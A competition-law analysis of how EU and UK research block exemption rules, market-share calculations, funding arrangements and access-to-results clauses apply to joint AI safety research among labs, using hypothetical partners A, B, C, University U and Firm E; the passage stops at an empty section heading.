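The first example in the Guidelines shows why the three-year horizon does not catch the labs. Two companies are each developing a miniaturised electronic component, and both expect to reach the market in about 18 months. No other company is working on a substitute. The two would be selling rival products well within three years, but the new component would not improve, substitute or replace any existing product, so there is no existing market in which they could be actual or potential competitors. The European Commission concludes that they compete in innovation only,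 that Article 6(2) applies, and that there is no market share limit. The Commission and national authorities can still withdraw the exemption from an agreement that harms innovation competition.

The Commission originally proposed a stricter rule. Article 6(3) of its March 2022 draft would have exempted companies competing in innovation only if at least three other independent and comparable research efforts remained. According to *The New EU and UK Competition Regimes for Horizontal Cooperation Agreements* (2023), a briefing by the law firm Clifford Chance, the draft would have excluded joint research towards a completely new market if the partners could have done the work independently and could not verify three such efforts.

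Companies and lawyers strongly objected to the test. Bristows, another law firm, asked in *Pharma beware EU consults on tighter rules for joint innovation* how partners could count other companies' research when it was doubtless confidential. The Commission held a workshop on the question in September 2022, with 33 participants from law firms, companies and associations. According to the Commission's *Review of the R&D Block Exemption Regulation* (2022), participants from all three groups called the test unworkable because companies do not know enough about their rivals' research. The information might be easy to collect in pharmaceuticals, where patent applications give some indication, but not in every industry. Most participants thought that a narrower version, covering only partners already active in comparable research, would be just as complex and uncertain. They suggested that the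 Commission withdraw the exemption in problem cases instead.

These were the participants' views, and the summary expressly does not represent the Commission's position, but the final Regulation does what they suggested. In recital 21, the European Commission reasons that agreements between companies that do not compete to supply existing products will eliminate effective innovation competition only in exceptional circumstances, provided the agreements meet the Regulation's other conditions. The Regulation therefore exempts these agreements whatever the companies' market share, and the exemption can be withdrawn in the exceptional cases. The Commission's *Explanatory Note on the Main Changes Proposed* acknowledges the concern behind the abandoned test, that the old rules might not protect innovation competition enough where nobody can apply a market share limit. The Commission responded by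 giving innovation competition more prominence, as the first section mentioned, and by adding articles on withdrawal.

AI labs would have struggled with the three-efforts test. Interpretability researchers publish a lot, so A, B and C could probably have named three outside groups working on similar questions. It would have been much harder to establish whether those groups' work was comparable, since a university team without access to the largest models may not be able to run the same experiments. For dangerous-capability testing, much of the relevant work is confidential for both security and commercial reasons.

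Some labs will still face the test because the United Kingdom kept a version of it in its block exemption, which runs until the end of 2035. Bristows' *The New EU R&D Block Exemption and Guidelines* (2023) explains that companies competing in innovation must show either that three or more comparable competing research efforts exist, or that three or more third parties could carry out equivalent research independently. The second option is probably easier for AI labs, because they only have to show what other organisations could do. But if a consortium needs both exemptions, its early interpretability research could qualify in the EU without a count of rivals and still need one in the UK.

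## Calculating the 25% combined market share

When two or more partners in a joint research project compete, Article 6(1)(a) of the Regulation sets a limit. On the day they sign, the partners together may have at most 25% of the relevant product and technology markets, meaning the markets for whatever existing products and technologies the results could improve, substitute or replace. If they are within the limit on that day, the exemption lasts as long as the research does, even if their shares grow later. (Partners who also exploit the results together face a second share test, seven years after launch.)

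On the example shares the arithmetic is easy:

| Partners | Market | Combined share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, with U or E | AI models | 30% + 15% + 8% = 53% | Over the limit |
| A and C | AI models | 30% + 8% = 38% | Over the limit |
| B and C | AI models | 15% + 8% = 23% | Within the limit |
| A and U | AI models | 30% | No limit, because only A competes |
| A, B, C and E | Testing tools | 0% + 6% + 0% + 12% = 18% | Within the limit |

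The evaluation project therefore meets or exceeds the 25% threshold depending on which market its results improve, even if the partners and contract stay the same. The previous section discusses that choice of market.

Lab A is over the limit by itself, so it cannot use the exemption when it works with any competitor, however small, on research that improves AI models. Even a start-up with no sales yet would count as a competitor if it was likely to launch a model within three years.

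B and C are only two percentage points below the 25% threshold, and "AI models" may be too broad a market. The European Commission's *Commission Notice on the definition of the relevant market* (2024) defines a product market as the products that customers regard as interchangeable, given their characteristics, prices and intended use. A company that wants a coding assistant may not see a general chatbot as a substitute. If B had 22% of the market for coding assistants and C had 9%, their combined share would be 31%, and a project to improve coding assistants would not pass the 25% test.

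Labs cannot rely on their industry's usage to define the relevant market. The Commission warns in its notice on market definition that businesses often use "market" loosely, to mean a whole sector or the area where they sell. Labs also cannot rely fully on past decisions, since the Commission is free to define a market differently in each new case. But the Commission leaves the definition open when every plausible one leads to the same result, and labs can do the same if the partners' combined share is under 25% on each plausible market.

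### Whose sales count

Each partner's share includes the sales of its connected undertakings. Google DeepMind belongs to Google, so if its researchers joined the interpretability project, all of Google's model sales would count, including those of its cloud business.

Minority shareholders are more complicated because several large technology companies own parts of their rivals. Microsoft's stake in OpenAI fell from about 27% in October 2025 to 24% in September 2026, according to Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026). Microsoft also gave up its control over the company in October 2025. Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, stresses that the board is appointed by the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit behind the company, and not by Microsoft. On these facts, Microsoft does not have a majority of the votes, power over the board or a right to manage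 OpenAI, so its AI sales do not count towards OpenAI's market share. The Foundation is a connected undertaking because it appoints the board. If it controlled another company that sold AI models, that company's sales would count.

*Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Amazon held 14.6% of Anthropic and Google 13.4% at its stock market listing in November 2026, all in non-voting shares. Amazon also has notes that it could convert into more shares under certain conditions, which would raise its stake to at most 23.6%. The seven founders keep control through their own company, which *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (EconoTimes, 2026) projects will hold 50.1% of the votes. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body, can eventually appoint a majority of the directors, according to inter.capital.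 The founders' company is therefore a connected undertaking, and the Trust would become one once it gained that power. Neither would change the combined market share unless it also controlled another supplier of AI models.

Anthropic depends commercially on both shareholders. According to Lichtenberg, it has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by 2036, and about 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces. But these purchase commitments don't give Google or Amazon votes, power over the board or a right to manage the company. A safety project between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind would therefore have to count the sales of OpenAI, Anthropic and the whole Google group, but could leave out those of Microsoft and Amazon. Stakes change quickly, so the partners should record the position on the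 day they sign.

Article 7(4) of the Regulation divides the market share of a jointly controlled company equally among the companies that control it (European Commission, *Nariadenie Komisie (EÚ) 2023/1066*, 2023, Slovak version). Suppose B has 6% of the market for testing tools, and B and an outside cloud provider jointly control a firm with another 10%. B adds half of the firm's share to its own and reaches 11%. With E's 12%, the partners have 23%, which is below the 25% threshold, whereas counting the firm's whole share would have put them at 28%. If B and E jointly controlled the firm instead, each would add 5%, and the partners' combined share of 28% would exceed the threshold.

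### Which sales count

Under Article 7, the partners calculate their market shares from the value of sales. If they cannot get data on value, they use volume, and if they cannot get that either, they may make estimates from other reliable information, such as research spending or research capabilities. They cannot choose user numbers just because these give a lower share.

The Regulation does not spell out what counts as "sales", but the Commission's notice on market definition gives some guidance. The Commission usually counts sales to third parties and leaves out sales within a group, which favours companies that use a lot of their own AI. Lab A's share does not rise when it uses its own model to write its own code or runs its own test suite before a release. A transfer of a model from Google DeepMind to another part of Google would not count either, although Google's sales of the finished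 model to customers would.

The geographic market can change the figures considerably. If the market is European, the partners count all suppliers' sales to customers in Europe, wherever the suppliers are based, and leave out European suppliers' exports. A lab with 30% of worldwide sales may have 20% or 40% of European sales. The Commission considers that research efforts tend to be global, so a technology market may well be wider than the market for products that use the technology.

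AI labs also have to decide how to value a sale when a customer buys a model through a cloud provider that keeps a fee. Anthropic includes sales through cloud partners in its revenue, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some of them (*OpenAI заработала рекордные $10 млрд за квартал*, 2026). Neither the Regulation nor the Guidelines address the point. The sensible approach is to value every supplier's sales at the price the customer pays and to count each sale once. If Anthropic and Google were both parties to the research agreement, a sale of Claude through Google's cloud should not appear in both companies' figures.

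The partners then have to divide their combined sales by total market sales, which are harder to find. The Commission accepts estimates where companies have no precise shares, and can check them against industry studies, internal documents or figures it collects from other suppliers. If B and C overestimated the total market by a tenth, their true share would be 25.3% rather than 23%, which is above the 25% threshold.

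Collecting the figures is also risky, because rivals should not exchange recent European sales data broken down by product. Each lab could instead send its numbers to an outside law firm that reports back only the combined share.

### Technology that others license

Under the Guidelines, when a company licenses out its technology, the European Commission calculates its share of the technology market by adding its own sales of all products that contain the technology to those of all its licensees, then dividing the total by all sales of competing products. The Commission prefers this to counting licence fees because reliable data on fees are hard to get and fees may understate how important a technology is.

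Counting licensees' sales could put the evaluation project over the limit. Suppose B has developed a method for scoring dangerous-ability tests and licenses it to several outside firms, whose tools make up 9% of testing-tool sales. B and E still have a combined 18% of the product market. In the market for testing technology, B has 15% (its own 6% plus the licensees' 9%), and E has 12% if it uses its own method in all its tools, for a combined 27%. The 25% limit applies to both product and technology markets, so the project would exceed it even though B's own sales have not changed.

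The method appears in the Guidelines, not in Article 7. Partners who exceed the 25% limit only because of their licensees could argue that the Regulation does not require the method, but this would put them in dispute with the Commission, which wrote both texts.

### Shares that change within a year

The partners normally use sales from the calendar year before they sign. An agreement signed in December 2026 would use 2025 sales, and one signed in January 2027 would use 2026 sales. The difference between the two years is larger in AI than in most industries. Anthropic's revenue was $4.59 billion in the whole of 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*.

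The companies' ranking can change too. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.38 billion, according to ABC Color's *Anthropic actualiza su folleto de salida a bolsa* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost three times as much as a year earlier, so it must have been above $3.3 billion in the third quarter of 2025. By the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic was ahead with about $17 billion. Even allowing for the different ways of counting cloud sales, a market share from 2025 is a poor guide to the companies' relative strength at the end of 2026.

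If a single year's market shares are unrepresentative, Article 7(3) requires the partners to use the average of their shares over the three preceding calendar years. The Guidelines mention markets where companies bid for contracts, markets with a few very large orders, and years with a shock to supply or demand. Averaging helps in those cases because any one year may be atypical. It works poorly for AI, because in a market that grows several times over in a year, a three-year average reflects the current market less closely than the single year does.

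Suppose B's share of the AI model market was 3% in 2023, 9% in 2024 and 15% in 2025, and C's was 1%, 3% and 8%. Their three-year averages are 9% and 4%, or 13% combined. Suppose also that their sales so far in 2026 would give them a combined share of 31%. If they sign in December 2026, they are under the 25% limit on both the ordinary rule, which uses their 2025 share of 23%, and the exception, which uses the 13% average. If they wait until January 2027, their share will be about 31% and they will exceed the limit, unless 2026 counts as unrepresentative.

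The notice on market definition allows the Commission to use shorter periods, or to project shares into the future, when a market is going through structural change. But that notice is general guidance, and Article 7 gives the partners only the two periods. Labs that sign in December so they can use an older year's figures therefore seem to comply with the text, though an authority that later examined the project could withdraw the exemption for the future. The partners would still benefit from calculating their share for the latest months, to see how far the legal figure is from their current share.

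### Free products and open-weight models

OpenAI told investors that about 100 million people, or 8.5% of ChatGPT's weekly users, pay for it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The rest add nothing to the value of its subscription sales. The Commission considers that a free product can have a relevant market, and for such products it looks at measures such as active users, downloads or time spent.

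The method is less clear when a company gives away one version of a product and sells another. Data on sales value exist, so under the wording of Article 7(2) the partners should use them. But if free and paid chatbots are substitutes, an authority might reply that sales value alone misses much of the competition. The safest course is to calculate market share by both value and volume. When a lab includes a testing tool in its developer platform at no extra charge, the tool has no sales value of its own, so the partners may have to use the number of customers or tests instead.

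Open-weight models are models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Free downloads add nothing to the total value of sales, so measuring by value makes the labs that charge for their models look larger than they would by use. Suppose open-weight models outside the project handled a third of all use but earned nothing. A, B and C would still have 53% by value but only about 35% by use, assuming that paid use is spread among the labs in the same way as sales. Open-weight models would have to handle about 53% of all use before the three labs' share by use fell to 25%, and even then Article 7 would not let them switch to usage figures as long as sales figures were available.

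If one of the partners publishes an open-weight model, its calculated share may be too low instead. For example, if C releases one under a licence and cloud companies charge customers to run it, their sales might count as C's, because in a technology market these companies look a lot like licensees. The Guidelines do not discuss open-weight models, and their reasoning about licence fees suggests that the Commission had paid licences in mind. But the stated reason for the rule, that fees may understate a technology's position, applies even more strongly when the fee is zero. B and C's combined share is only two percentage points below the threshold, so if C had such a model, they should check the cloud companies' sales.

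### Published figures are not market shares

Lawyers will be tempted to start from figures in the news. Three that were in circulation in 2026 rank OpenAI and Anthropic quite differently.

Anthropic reported about $17 billion of revenue for the third quarter of 2026 in a stock market filing, and OpenAI reported $10 billion in an investor presentation that reached the press. Anthropic would have 63% and OpenAI 37% if they were the only two suppliers. This split leaves out other suppliers, and the revenue figures are worldwide and combine products that may belong to different markets, such as chatbot subscriptions and access to models for developers.

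Press reports often use an annualised run rate instead, which projects recent sales over a year. Anthropic's was $4 billion in July 2025 and above $9 billion by January 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO*. Its actual 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, so a lawyer who used the January run rate for that year would roughly double the figure.

Measuring market share by users favours OpenAI. The figures it gave investors imply about 1.2 billion weekly users. This count is also worldwide. Many people use several chatbots, so adding up companies' users counts them more than once. User numbers are also a poor measure of a company's position with businesses, where one contract may cover thousands of employees.

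Surveys of business spending look most like market shares because they report percentages, but they are estimates based on participants' answers, while Article 7 starts from actual sales. In a survey by the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, Anthropic's Claude had 54% of the market for business coding tools and OpenAI had 21%, according to an early 2026 overview on penchan-co.pages.dev. Coding tools may turn out to be a relevant market. Menlo also has a stake in Anthropic worth more than $14 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO*. The stake doesn't make the survey wrong, but a competition authority would want a second source.

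These figures are still useful for a rough first check. If two labs' combined share is far above 25% by revenue, users and business spending, they are unlikely to meet the threshold on a market for AI models. Figures close to 25% would be largely inconclusive.

### When a new member joins

Research consortia often grow, but the Regulation has no rule for partners who join later. It is therefore unclear whether a new member resets the date on which market shares are measured.

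Suppose B and C sign in December 2026 with a combined share of 23%, and A asks to join two years later. A's accession almost certainly requires a new calculation using the previous year's sales, because Article 6 concerns the combined share of *the parties*, and A was not a party in 2026. If the original calculation still applied, two small labs could avoid the threshold by signing first and admitting the market leader later. With A's 30%, the larger group would exceed the 25% threshold.

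University U, which sells nothing, is a harder case. Suppose U joins B and C in 2028, when the two labs' combined market share has grown to 31%. If U's accession counts as a new agreement, the labs lose the exemption by admitting a partner that adds nothing to their market power. If it does not, they keep an exemption they could no longer get for a new agreement. The second result fits better with the Regulation, which deliberately lets partners outgrow the limit during the research and aims to give companies legal certainty. A cautious lawyer would still not rely on it, since a contract revised to add a party closely resembles a new agreement.

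The partners can reduce the risk through the way they structure their contracts. They could include likely members, and count their shares, from the start. They could hire U as an outside contractor for particular experiments, which leaves the parties unchanged. Or they could leave the contract between B and C as it is and sign another with the newcomer for a separate piece of work. If the second contract failed the share test, B and C would have a good argument that the first was still exempt.

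## Paying others to do the research

The 25% market share limit works differently for paid-for research than for the joint research in the previous section. In paid-for research, a *financing party* pays for the work and does none of it. If it competes with the researcher, it must also count the shares of the other companies it pays to work on the same product or technology.

### Contracts, joint appointments and grants

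Research is paid-for when Firm E is a party to the agreement and the labs only pay (see the section on research agreements). It is joint when the labs together appoint E as an outside contractor, even if none of the labs' own staff runs an experiment. Labs can also give money to a fund that awards grants to researchers. The Regulation has no category for this, so its treatment depends on what the labs have agreed.

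E will sign a contract with the labs even when they appoint it jointly, so its signature doesn't settle whether it is a party to the research agreement. It looks like a party if it helps to shape the project and acquires rights in the results, and like an outside contractor if it delivers work to the labs' specification for a fee.

The contract with E probably needs a separate assessment either way. The European Commission's Guidelines require one when partners appoint a third party to exploit their results, and the same reasoning seems to apply to research. In the example, the agreement among the three labs would face no market-share limit in testing tools, because only B sells them. The contract with E would combine B's and E's shares, for a total of 18%.

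If the results improve AI models, a joint appointment doesn't help, because A, B and C still have 53% of the AI model market, but a lab that pays alone avoids this problem. Suppose Lab A finances University U's research on making models less deceptive. Of the two, only A sells AI models, so its 30% share does not matter. Lab A can use the exemption for this contract, but not for doing the same research with a rival. B and C could each do the same. But if the three first agreed on who would pay for which project, an authority could treat their contracts as one arrangement among rivals.

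For a fund, a lawyer should ask:

1. Did the labs agree on specific research, or only to contribute money?
2. Who chooses the recipients and designs the work?
3. Do the labs get rights to the results that outsiders do not?
4. Did any lab promise to cut back or redirect its own research?

An agreement to pay into a fund before anyone has chosen a project resembles the renewable energy memorandum in Example 4 of the Guidelines, which was too general to be a research agreement. A donation without conditions probably doesn't restrict competition and needs no exemption. But if the labs pick E, specify the test suite and receive it before anyone else, they have in effect jointly appointed E.

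### A funder that competes with the researcher

For paid-for research, Article 6(1)(b) applies the 25% limit to the combined market share of the financing party and every undertaking with which it has research agreements relating to the same contract product or technology. In recital 15, the European Commission explains its concern that a company financing several competitors' research on the same product might shut others out of the market, especially if it obtains the exclusive right to exploit the results.

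Suppose Lab B, with 6% of the market for testing tools, pays outside firms to develop a test suite instead of working on it itself. It first hires E, then two more hypothetical testing firms, F (5%) and G (4%).

| Contract | Shares counted | Total | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| B pays E | 6% + 12% | 18% | Yes |
| B then pays F | 6% + 12% + 5% | 23% | Yes |
| B then pays G | 6% + 12% + 5% + 4% | 27% | No |

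The third contract is not exempt, although B and G together hold only 10% of the market. G loses the exemption because of contracts it did not sign and may not know about. G should ask B before signing to confirm what other research on the same product B finances. A law firm could check the total without showing G the other contracts.

The contracts with E and F keep their exemption, because the parties apply the limit on the day they sign. If B had hired E last, the contract with E would have failed instead. If B had signed all three on the same day, it would probably have had to count the other two firms for each contract, and all three would have failed. The Guidelines do not explain whether a contract that has already ended still counts.

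B cannot solve the problem by giving F a contract that falls outside the Regulation, because the European Commission counts those agreements too. B has a better argument if G's work concerns a different contract product, for example if E and F develop tests for hacking while G develops tests for help with biological weapons. A contract product is what the research produces, not the whole market where it is sold, so separate tools may be different products. That would be much harder to argue for three modules of one suite.

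B could also do some of the research with G. The project would then be joint research, and only B and G's combined share of 10% would count. B's part could be small, so Article 6(1)(b) is fairly easy to avoid, but B would still be a financing party if it did no actual research.

The opposite can happen when several labs pay. If A, B and C all finance E under one agreement, a cautious lawyer would check each lab's other contracts. If A separately paid another testing firm with a 10% share to develop the same suite, the combined share would rise from 18% to 28%, even though A sells no testing tools.

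### A funder that does not compete with the researcher

If the financing party and the researcher are not competitors, Article 6(2) applies and there is no market share limit. Lab A sells no testing tools. If it would not realistically start selling them within three years, it could sign separate contracts with testing firms that together held 60% of the market, and each contract would be exempt. B, which has 6% of the market, would reach the limit when it signed with a third small firm.

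This is an odd result, since A could shut other labs out of the testing market at least as easily as B could. The limit applies only if at least two parties to the same agreement compete. Recital 15, read alone, might support a limit here too, because it refers to one party financing research "carried out by competitors" without specifying whose competitors. An authority worried about A's contracts would therefore have to withdraw the exemption.

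Example 2 of the European Commission's Guidelines covers a simpler case, in which a pesticide producer pays a university for research and does none of it itself. The producer alone may exploit the results, and the university may use them only for further research.

The producer and the university are not competitors, so the producer's market share is irrelevant. Every party must normally have full access to the results, but Article 3(5) allows academic bodies to agree to use them only for further research, so the university's restricted rights are permitted. The Commission concludes that the agreement is exempt if it meets the Regulation's other conditions.

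Lab A could use the same structure to pay University U for a better tracing method. A could keep the commercial rights, but it could not stop U from building on the method in later research. Research institutes can also agree to use the results only for further research, as can companies that supply research as a commercial service and don't normally exploit the results. Firm E probably could not, because it sells testing tools. An evaluator that only did research for clients would be more likely to qualify.

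Many contracts of this kind will not need the exemption. For example, the Commission says that research agreements generally do not restrict competition when a company outsources work it previously did in-house to a university or research institute.

### The AI Safety Fund

Four rival developers, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, pay into the AI Safety Fund together with philanthropic donors including Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* puts the fund at more than $10 million. The Forum's December 2025 *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* reports 11 grants worth more than $5 million in total, chosen from over 100 proposals. The recipients included universities and the evaluation organisations Apollo Research and SecureBio.

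It has become harder to say who chooses the work. The Meridian Institute at first administered the fund independently, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants*, so the labs could plausibly describe themselves as donors. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum has since managed the fund directly. Because the Forum is an association of the labs, Article 101 can apply to its grant decisions. The public announcements do not show whether individual labs influence particular grants.

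The fund also specifies some of the research it wants. The AI Safety Fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* (2024) asked for studies comparing how people perform cyber tasks with and without AI help, and required representative participants and robust comparison groups. Any qualified applicant could respond, so the call is weaker evidence of a joint appointment than a commission for one chosen firm. The closest case may be the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures whether models could help someone do dangerous virology work. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the Forum supported the test's development through the fund. If the labs had jointly specified the test and appointed SecureBio to build it, the project would be joint research.

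If the Forum is only a financing party, it is unlikely to compete with the recipients, so no market-share limit applies. But an authority might look past the Forum to the labs behind it, some of which supply testing tools. Recipients can also be commercial. A call reproduced in UC Santa Cruz's *Open Call Meridian Institute AI Safety Fund Awards* (2024) was open to "for-profit mission-driven entities" as well as universities and non-profits. Even then, few market shares would be combined under Article 6(1)(b), because the 2025 grants cover very different work, from monitors for scheming AI agents to the detection of dangerous proteins.

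The Forum's announcements do not set out who owns the results. A lawyer would have to look for that in the grant contracts.

### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is a larger fund led by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It launched in July 2025 with over £15 million. By the time it announced its first 60 grants, new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million (about a fifth) from OpenAI, according to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also funders, alongside public bodies and philanthropies. Applications are now closed and a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project*.

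The labs appear to have less control here than in a joint appointment. More than 800 applicants proposed their own research, and the UK AI Security Institute shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a board then assessed the full proposals. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that the company's money does not influence the selection process and only increases the number of projects the fund can support. However, the Institute's *How to apply* allows each funder to score applications by its own criteria and set its own contract terms. A lab that used these powers to steer grants towards research it wanted would look less like a donor.

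According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025), recipients own the intellectual property they develop, and the Project receives a worldwide, royalty-free licence that it can sub-license. This gives the funding side broad access to the results, but the document does not specify whether each contributing lab may use the licence. Restrictions on publication are settled case by case, depending on the funder.

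Article 101 probably does not apply to the government when it gives grants, because a public body that funds research for a public purpose is not normally engaged in economic activity. The analysis changes if a lab signs a funding agreement itself. A mathematics department would not be the lab's competitor. But one of the first grants went to LawZero, a non-profit founded by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio that is developing its own AI system, Scientist AI. If LawZero was likely to supply that system as an alternative to the labs' models within three years, it would be a potential competitor. The exemption would then not cover an agreement in which Lab A, with 30% of the market for AI models, paid LawZero for research to improve such models.

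### Paying with credits

Labs increasingly support outside research with access to their models instead of cash. In October 2026 the British government announced £100 million for an AI Biosecurity Lab to detect and track biological threats (The Straits Times, *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*). OpenAI and Anthropic will provide up to £200 million in model credits for the government's biosecurity work, and Google DeepMind will contribute expertise and research support (Eastern Eye, *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*).

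The Regulation does not define financing. Credits cover a cost that the recipient would otherwise pay in cash, so the cautious view is that a lab that gives credits but does no research is a financing party. On that view, OpenAI and Anthropic would be financing parties if they signed a research agreement with the new lab, while DeepMind might be doing some of the research. The government has given few details of how the lab will work, so it is too early to classify the arrangement.

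A funder can also become a researcher by giving technical help. Thinking Machines' *Safety Research Grants* offers recipients up to six months of model access and support from the AI company, with scheduled check-ins. Answering questions about a model is support, but if the company's staff designed experiments or analysed the results, they would be carrying out research and the project would be joint.

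## Writing the clauses on access to results and existing know-how

A research agreement can satisfy the market share rules and still lose the exemption because it omits a required clause on access. Article 3 of the Regulation requires the contract to give every partner full access to the final results. Under Article 4, unless the partners exploit the results jointly, the contract must also give each partner access to any secret know-how the others already hold that is indispensable for it to exploit the results. Both articles require the agreement to "stipulate" this access, so partners that share everything in practice but leave it out of the contract do not qualify.

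Bristows counted these two conditions among the major weaknesses that the Commission's draft carried over from the old rules. Universities seem to mind them less. *DG COMP proposals to amend the R&D Horizontal Block Exemption Regulation* (Bain, MacDonald and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Commission, found no major concern about access to results, because partners generally see it as a fair return for what each contributed. But the interviewees came from universities, small companies and a large electronics institute. Competing AI labs have more to lose by sharing, and some safety findings are dangerous to share at all.

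### What full access covers

Partners need access for further research and for exploitation, which includes selling or licensing the resulting products and applying the resulting technology. If Lab B runs the tracing software on its next model before releasing it, B is probably exploiting the results. If B's researchers use the same software to study how models plan ahead, they are doing further research.

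Access must include the intellectual property rights and know-how the project produces. A paper describing the tracing method is therefore not enough if Lab A withholds access to its patent on the method or to the code that makes it work on large models.

The condition applies only to *final* results, so the partners can decide who sees unfinished work. Every partner must have access to a final result as soon as it is available, and the European Commission notes in its Guidelines that this may be before the project ends. If the interpretability project runs for four years and completes a tracing method in the first, the partners cannot wait until the fourth to share it with one another.

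Neither the Regulation nor the Guidelines define "final", so the contract should. For example, a method could become final once University U has reproduced its main finding on a second model. Without a definition, a lab that wanted to delay access could argue that the work needed another round of checks. The definition should also cover failures. If the team spends a year showing that an approach does not work, knowing this would save a year for a rival about to try it, so the cautious reading is that this is a final result too.

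The partners may charge each other for access, as long as the price does not effectively block it. The European Commission explains in recital 12 that such payments can make up for unequal contributions. If Lab A supplied most of the computing power, C could pay A for using the results. There is no fixed ceiling, and a fee that C would barely notice could shut out U, so the partners should consider each payer separately. They should also agree on the fee, or a formula for it, when they sign, because a clause granting access "on terms to be agreed" leaves a partner without access if negotiations fail.

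The access conditions apply throughout the agreement, whereas the partners normally check their market shares only once for the research phase. If an amendment in the third year removed one partner's access, the agreement would lose the exemption.

### The two limits that partners may agree

Universities, research institutes and some research companies can agree to use the results only for further research. The European Commission's Guidelines list these groups separately, and only the companies have to be ones that do not normally exploit results themselves, so U could accept a research-only clause even if it had spin-off companies. This is useful because almost all universities and research centres do both research and exploitation, as Bain and colleagues found.

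The other exception allows any partners to limit their rights of exploitation, in particular by dividing exploitation between them. A could have the right to use the tracing software in chatbots, B in coding assistants and C in medical products. Limits on output or sales could remove the agreement's exemption, but the European Commission states in recital 19 that limits on the field of use do not count as such limits. Dividing fields is a form of joint exploitation, so Article 4 no longer applies, but the conditions in the next section do.

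Both exceptions concern exploitation. Under the Guidelines, partners cannot restrict access for further research.

### "Safety use only"

Safety researchers may well want a clause under which the partners can use the results only to make AI systems safer. A method that shows how a model reasons may also show how to improve its reasoning, and a lab may not want its safety budget to help rivals develop their next models faster.

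Such a clause would restrict both exploitation and research. Lab B could not use the tracing software to speed up its coding assistant, and its scientists could not use the results to study how to build more capable models. The restriction on research conflicts with Article 3, which gives every partner access for further research, whatever its purpose.

The labs could argue that recital 11 leaves room for exceptions, since it says access for research should "generally" not be limited. This argument is weak because Article 3 itself contains no exception based on the purpose of the research, and the European Commission allows none in the Guidelines. A ban on capability research could also be one of the bans on independent research that remove the exemption from the whole agreement. A later section covers those bans.

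The restriction on exploitation is more likely to be allowed, because the Regulation accepts limits on fields of use. But "safety" describes a motive more than a field. A model that invents fewer facts is both safer and easier to sell, so the partners would argue about whether a given improvement was for safety or for sales. A clause that listed specific activities, such as testing before release and monitoring models in use, would be much easier to apply.

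A harder problem is that partners who divide up fields usually leave each field to somebody, whereas if A, B and C all gave up the same commercial uses, none of them would develop those uses. The wording of the Regulation's definition of specialisation covers this clause, because it includes restrictions that partners impose on each other. However, the European Commission warns in the Guidelines that companies may use a research agreement to limit the improvement of a jointly developed technology, which can restrict competition by object. In the *Car Emissions* case, which the Commission decided in 2021, five car manufacturers had agreed not to make an emission-cleaning system work better than the law required. The labs would have a far better motive, but they would also be promising not to make full use of a technology they had developed together.

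A lab can decide for itself to use the results only for safety, since Article 3 requires access to the results but does not oblige anyone to use them. But if the three labs agreed to adopt the same policy, it would be treated like a clause restricting use to safety, even if they called it voluntary, because informal understandings also count as agreements.

Most consortia would probably do best with a limit on named commercial fields and no limit on research. Labs that consider a research limit essential would have to give up the block exemption and rely on an individual assessment.

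### Dangerous findings

The evaluation project will produce material that the partners do not want to spread, such as test tasks on making pathogens more transmissible, or working solutions to tasks on breaking into networks. Suppose A, B and E do not trust C's security and want to keep the biology tasks from C. Article 3 has no exception for security. If the tasks are final results, withholding them denies C full access, and the whole agreement loses the exemption.

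The partners could control how people handle the material instead of excluding a partner. Each partner would name a few vetted researchers, who would work with the tasks on a secure system that logs their activity and prevents copying. The same rules would apply to everyone, including the lab that wrote the tasks. This is defensible as full access if C can still use the tasks for any research it chooses and to test its own models. It is much harder to defend if C's staff can read the tasks but not run them. Neither the Regulation nor the Guidelines discusses security measures, so this interpretation is not settled.

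A separate contract is legally cleaner. A, B and E could develop the biology tests under their own agreement, with C as a partner only in the rest of the suite. Article 3 requires access for the parties to the agreement, and C would not be a party. The split has to be real, so C should neither pay for the biology work nor contribute staff to it. C, the lab with the weakest security, would then have no access to the biology tests, which is a disadvantage for safety.

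The partners can also leave by-products out of the definition of results. For example, they can leave out transcripts in which a model gives dangerous answers, because nobody needs those to run the finished suite. The tasks themselves are harder to leave out because they make up most of the suite.

A contract can make access subject to mandatory law, because if export control or secrecy law forbids a lab to share something with a foreign partner, the law, not the partners, imposes the restriction. A lab's internal security policy would not count as mandatory law.

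Partners may also want to give the developer of a vulnerable model time to fix it before the others learn of the problem. Because confirming a finding is part of the research, the contract could treat the finding as final only after that developer has had, say, 30 days to confirm it. A six-month embargo would look more like withholding a final result.

An authority may never examine these clauses. VBB's *The new Horizontal Guidelines* (2023), a law firm's note, reports practically no case law on research agreements and very few investigations. A more likely threat is that one partner uses competition law in a dispute with the others to escape a clause it no longer likes. If C were refused the biology tasks, it might argue that the agreement was not exempt and that it no longer had to respect a restriction in it.

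### Findings about one lab's own model

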